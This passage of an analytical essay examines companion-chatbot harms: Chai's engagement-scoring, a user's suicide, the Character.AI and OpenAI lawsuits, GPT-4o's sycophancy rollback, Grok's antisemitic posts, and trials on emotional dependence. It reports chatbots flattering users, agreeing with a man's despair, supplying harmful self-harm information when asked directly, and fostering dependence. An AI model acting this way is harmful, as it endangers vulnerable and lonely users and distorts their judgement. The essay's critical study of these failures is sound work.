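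where y = 1 means that users found the reply engaging. The chatbot sent the reply with the highest score.

Chai's researchers inferred which replies were engaging from 50 million partial conversations, so nobody at Chai had to judge them. One method counted a reply as engaging if the user went on talking. The most successful version also required that the user had not asked for a different reply. Over 30 days, the chatbot kept 30 per cent more users with this version than with no scoring of replies.

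Microsoft had used a similar step in DialoGPT to avoid dull replies, but Chai used it to keep people talking. This measure counts a lonely person who can't stop writing as a success, just as it does someone having a good time. Irvine and colleagues also measured star ratings and how often people asked for a new reply, but their paper reports no measure of whether users were better or worse off. They do not identify the version that talked to Pierre, so the paper shows what the company was aiming for but can't explain his conversations.

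The scoring model was GPT-2. The smallest version lengthened conversations by 28 per cent and the full version by 33 per cent. OpenAI had published the smallest version without delay in February 2019, so its caution about releasing the larger ones would have made little difference to Chai.

After Pierre's death, Chai added a message that directed users to sources of help when they mentioned suicide. Vice's journalists tested the app and found that it still gave harmful information when they asked for it directly.

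### Who could have foreseen it

The 2021 framework came close to describing this death. Dinan and colleagues warned about unsafe advice in emergencies (the impostor effect), and also that a chatbot might agree with a user's statements about self-harm. They added that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health. They wanted software that could detect an intention to self-harm over the course of a conversation, and noted that this intention might look different in a chat than in a social media post.

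They described the harm precisely but had no test for it. EleutherAI could not have used their warning, because it had released GPT-J the month before. It could have used the 2018 study of voice assistants, which found that unsafe answers about medicines could have killed people. But its published reasons for release dealt with researchers and malicious users, not with people like Pierre.

Chai had less excuse, since the framework had been available for almost two years when the man died. The recommended remedy was also easy to implement. Meta's BlenderBot 3 gave prepared answers about self-harm from its launch in August 2022, but Chai added its message only after his death.

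In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On an app with 5 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 7,500 people a week. OpenAI also reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Dinan and colleagues had called for this kind of test four years earlier. Because the test conversations were difficult, the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9 per cent, but with so many users even a much lower rate would affect many people.

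### What the courts have decided

The lawsuits that followed concern later products. After leaving Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. It let people talk to chatbots that played characters, most of which other users had made. De Freitas had led the work on Meena and is listed first on its paper, as Daniel Adiwardana. Google kept Meena's weights, but people who knew how to build such a chatbot left the company.

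In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces the case through the court record. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. The defendants had argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

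She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Her examples of defects were the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems. Dinan and colleagues had suggested both an age limit and a way to report problems from within the chat when planning for a small research demo.

The court never decided whether the app caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and in October Garcia dropped the case for good. Three other families' suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes its announcement, which referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company was looking for a buyer, so the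 service may continue under another owner.

Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or helped people to harm themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a suit by a Canadian mother in a California court, and 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* describes a man who died at 40 after allegedly coming to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. American states have also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, Florida in June 2026 and at least six more on 14 October. Moen found that, by 25 October, no court had ruled on any of the states' suits or held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

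A settlement is not an admission of fault, and a company may settle a weak case against it to avoid a long trial. Settling also keeps evidence out of court. A trial in the Character.AI cases might have shown what the company's staff knew about the danger and when, which would have been the best available evidence on whether they foresaw it.

### From agreement to flattery

Microsoft had warned that DialoGPT might agree with unethical statements, but Dinan and colleagues tested for this "yea-sayer effect" using only insults to social groups. Such a test would have missed Eliza's agreement with Pierre's despair, because he was not insulting anybody.

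Flattery turned out to be the larger problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised poor ideas and encouraged rash decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The new version had done well in the usual tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update.

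DialoGPT had probably learned to agree from Reddit, whereas GPT-4o learned to flatter from its own users' approval. Cleaner training text would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery. A developer who relies on ratings to find the fault will also miss it, because people tend to like flattery. On Chai, 84 per cent of ratings were four stars, the highest possible, and under 2 per cent were the lowest.

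In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across both experiments, people trusted the flattering replies more and were more inclined to use that chatbot again.

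After a short conversation, participants said what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. The result is still important because the chatbot did not have to agree with anything hateful to cause harm. It also harmed the other person in the quarrel, who was not part of the conversation and could not give their side.

Dinan and colleagues deserve credit for raising this problem early, with their hypothetical companion that told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not propose a test for it. They thought well-chosen default settings might steer people towards what was better for them while leaving them free to choose. But Chai had the opposite incentive, as does any company that earns more when people stay longer.

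### Have unprovoked insults receded?

Before 2022, researchers dealt most thoroughly with the instigator effect, where the chatbot itself is offensive. They named it in almost every release note, tested for it and changed releases because of it. They were right about the danger, which Luda's users experienced. When Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in 2022, it promised that the chatbot would improve with use but admitted, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), that safety "remains an open problem".

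Since then, ordinary users of the main chatbots have had much less reason to expect unprovoked abuse. Developers now train models to refuse hateful requests, and recent complaints are more often about excessive warmth than rudeness. Measuring exactly how much has changed would require giving old and new models the same prompts.

A company can still bring the problem back by changing a chatbot's instructions. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised, as Microsoft had for Tay nine years earlier. It blamed an update that had exposed Grok to extremist posts and revived old instructions, including one not to fear offending people.

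Companion apps have a further difficulty, because their users may want a character to be cruel. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged people to starve and harm themselves, and that one called a user a "whale". Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the conversations date from 2025 and that the company has since added safety measures. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, which is some evidence of improvement, though a journalist's short trial could easily miss a rare failure.

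### Emotional dependence

Pierre's widow compared Eliza to a drug that he could not live without. Dinan and colleagues had foreseen such dependence but left it outside their scope. Their one example involving a child was of a parent who became ill from worry that a companion chatbot was making their child incapable of friendship, "even if empirical data turns out not show this pattern". They were right that a mistaken fear can do real harm, but their framework had no method for finding out whether the fear was mistaken.

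In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and other researchers at OpenAI and MIT had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. Talking about personal matters slightly increased loneliness compared with free conversation, but tended to reduce dependence.

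The experiment provides limited evidence about the effects of heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a kind of ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Participants used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day on average, whereas Pierre's widow said he turned to Eliza morning and night.

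In a newer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They studied about 3,500 people, some of them over a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over the weeks, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek such company in future. A month of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. Psychologists associate enjoying something less while wanting it more with dependence, so this trial is better evidence for the 2021 worry than the link between loneliness and heavy use.

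There is also some evidence that chatbots have prevented suicides. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app that then drew on GPT-3. Thirty of them credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. Like the widow's view of Eliza, this is testimony about what would have happened without the chatbot, so it would be inconsistent to believe one and dismiss the other. The survey also covered only people who had stayed with the app. A companion may well help some people in despair and harm others, which is how Dinan and colleagues had framed the problem.

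### What regulators did about companions

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering Replika in February 2023 to stop using Italians' personal data because of the risks to children. In 2025 it fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million, saying that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and had no working check on users' ages. Both actions relied on privacy rules, which the 2021 framework had left out. In Europe, those rules gave regulators a way to address a mainly emotional harm.

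As one of the framework's safeguards, Dinan and colleagues recommended keeping the option to withdraw access to a demo. But withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people who have become attached to it. When Luka limited Replika's erotic role play, Vice reported, some users who had come to depend on it had mental health crises, and the company restored the feature for some of them. A developer would have to plan for this harm before release.

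In September 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measured and limited harm to children from companion chatbots. New York and California passed laws that year requiring operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California also requires that, at least every three hours, operators remind users they know to be children to take a break.

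The rule on suicidal thoughts follows the advice of 2021 and addresses what went wrong with Eliza. Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is weaker protection against dependence. Pierre became attached to Eliza even though he knew it was a chatbot. His widow said in an interview in the AI Incident Database that he had told her so.

### Who would get the weights

The framework could miss a case like Chai's partly because Dinan and colleagues expected that published weights would "likely (although not definitely)" reach mostly people who understood machine learning. Bergman and colleagues repeated this assumption in September 2022.

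They were right about who downloads weights, but people who never download them can still use the models. A few skilled engineers at Chai gave 5 million users access to GPT-J. Those users could invent a character for the chatbot by writing a description, without programming, and other people could then talk to it. Chai did not do all the technical work itself, either. Irvine and colleagues also tried Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had adapted for conversation and published. Without any scoring of replies, it lengthened conversations by 16 per cent compared with Chai's own version.

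Under intended use, Dinan and colleagues did acknowledge that somebody might build a product from the published model, with unforeseen consequences, and that researchers might choose a release policy to limit this. But they did not consider such products under the next element, audience, where doing so would have changed the answer. A group that expected a consumer product would have had to plan for children, lonely people and people in crisis, just as a group running a demo would.

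A licence could have helped more here than it did against misuse, because a company with a name, investors and an app to sell has much more to lose than a spammer by breaking the terms. EleutherAI released GPT-J under a licence that allowed commercial use. EleutherAI could have added a condition that companies handle conversations about self-harm safely before offering the model to the public, but it would have needed the money and will to enforce this.

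OpenAI had more power over products built on GPT-3, because it controlled access. In 2021 the game designer Jason Rohrer was running a service on GPT-3 that let people create chatbots, and one man had used it to simulate his dead fiancée. The Register reported in September that OpenAI had cut off Rohrer's access after he refused its request to add filters and monitoring. Rohrer thought that monitoring such private conversations would be an intrusion. His objection is serious, but somebody has to be able to decide whether to require such safeguards before a vulnerable person starts talking to the chatbot. EleutherAI gave up that ability when it published GPT-J, which left the decision to Chai alone.

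The table compares what researchers foresaw with what happened, and keeps harms from the models of the period apart from those of later products.

| Harm | Foresight before 2022 | With models of the period | With later products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies | Named, weighted and tested; Microsoft and Google held back parts of their chatbots | Luda's replies about gay and transgender people | Rarer in ordinary use; Grok's posts in 2025; Kentucky's allegations |
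| Leaks of private messages | Dinan and colleagues named it after the Luda case but left it out of scope | 1,431 messages in Scatter Lab's files on GitHub | Outside this comparison |
| Agreement with bigotry | Microsoft named it; Dinan and colleagues tested it | DialoGPT agreed with most insults, by the best available measure | Outside this comparison |
| Flattery | Dinan and colleagues named it in an example, without a test | Eliza followed Pierre's reasoning | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update; experiments found people less willing to make amends |
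| Unsafe replies in a crisis | Dinan and colleagues named it precisely but had no test; Meta acted on it in 2022 | Pierre's death, with the cause uncertain | Suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, with no finding of liability by 25 October 2026 |
| Emotional dependence | Dinan and colleagues named it, then left relationships out of scope | Pierre's reliance on Eliza, according to his widow | Growing attachment in a month-long trial; new laws on companion chatbots |
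| Consumer apps built on open weights | Dinan and colleagues named it but still expected mostly skilled users | Chai's 5 million users | Outside this comparison |
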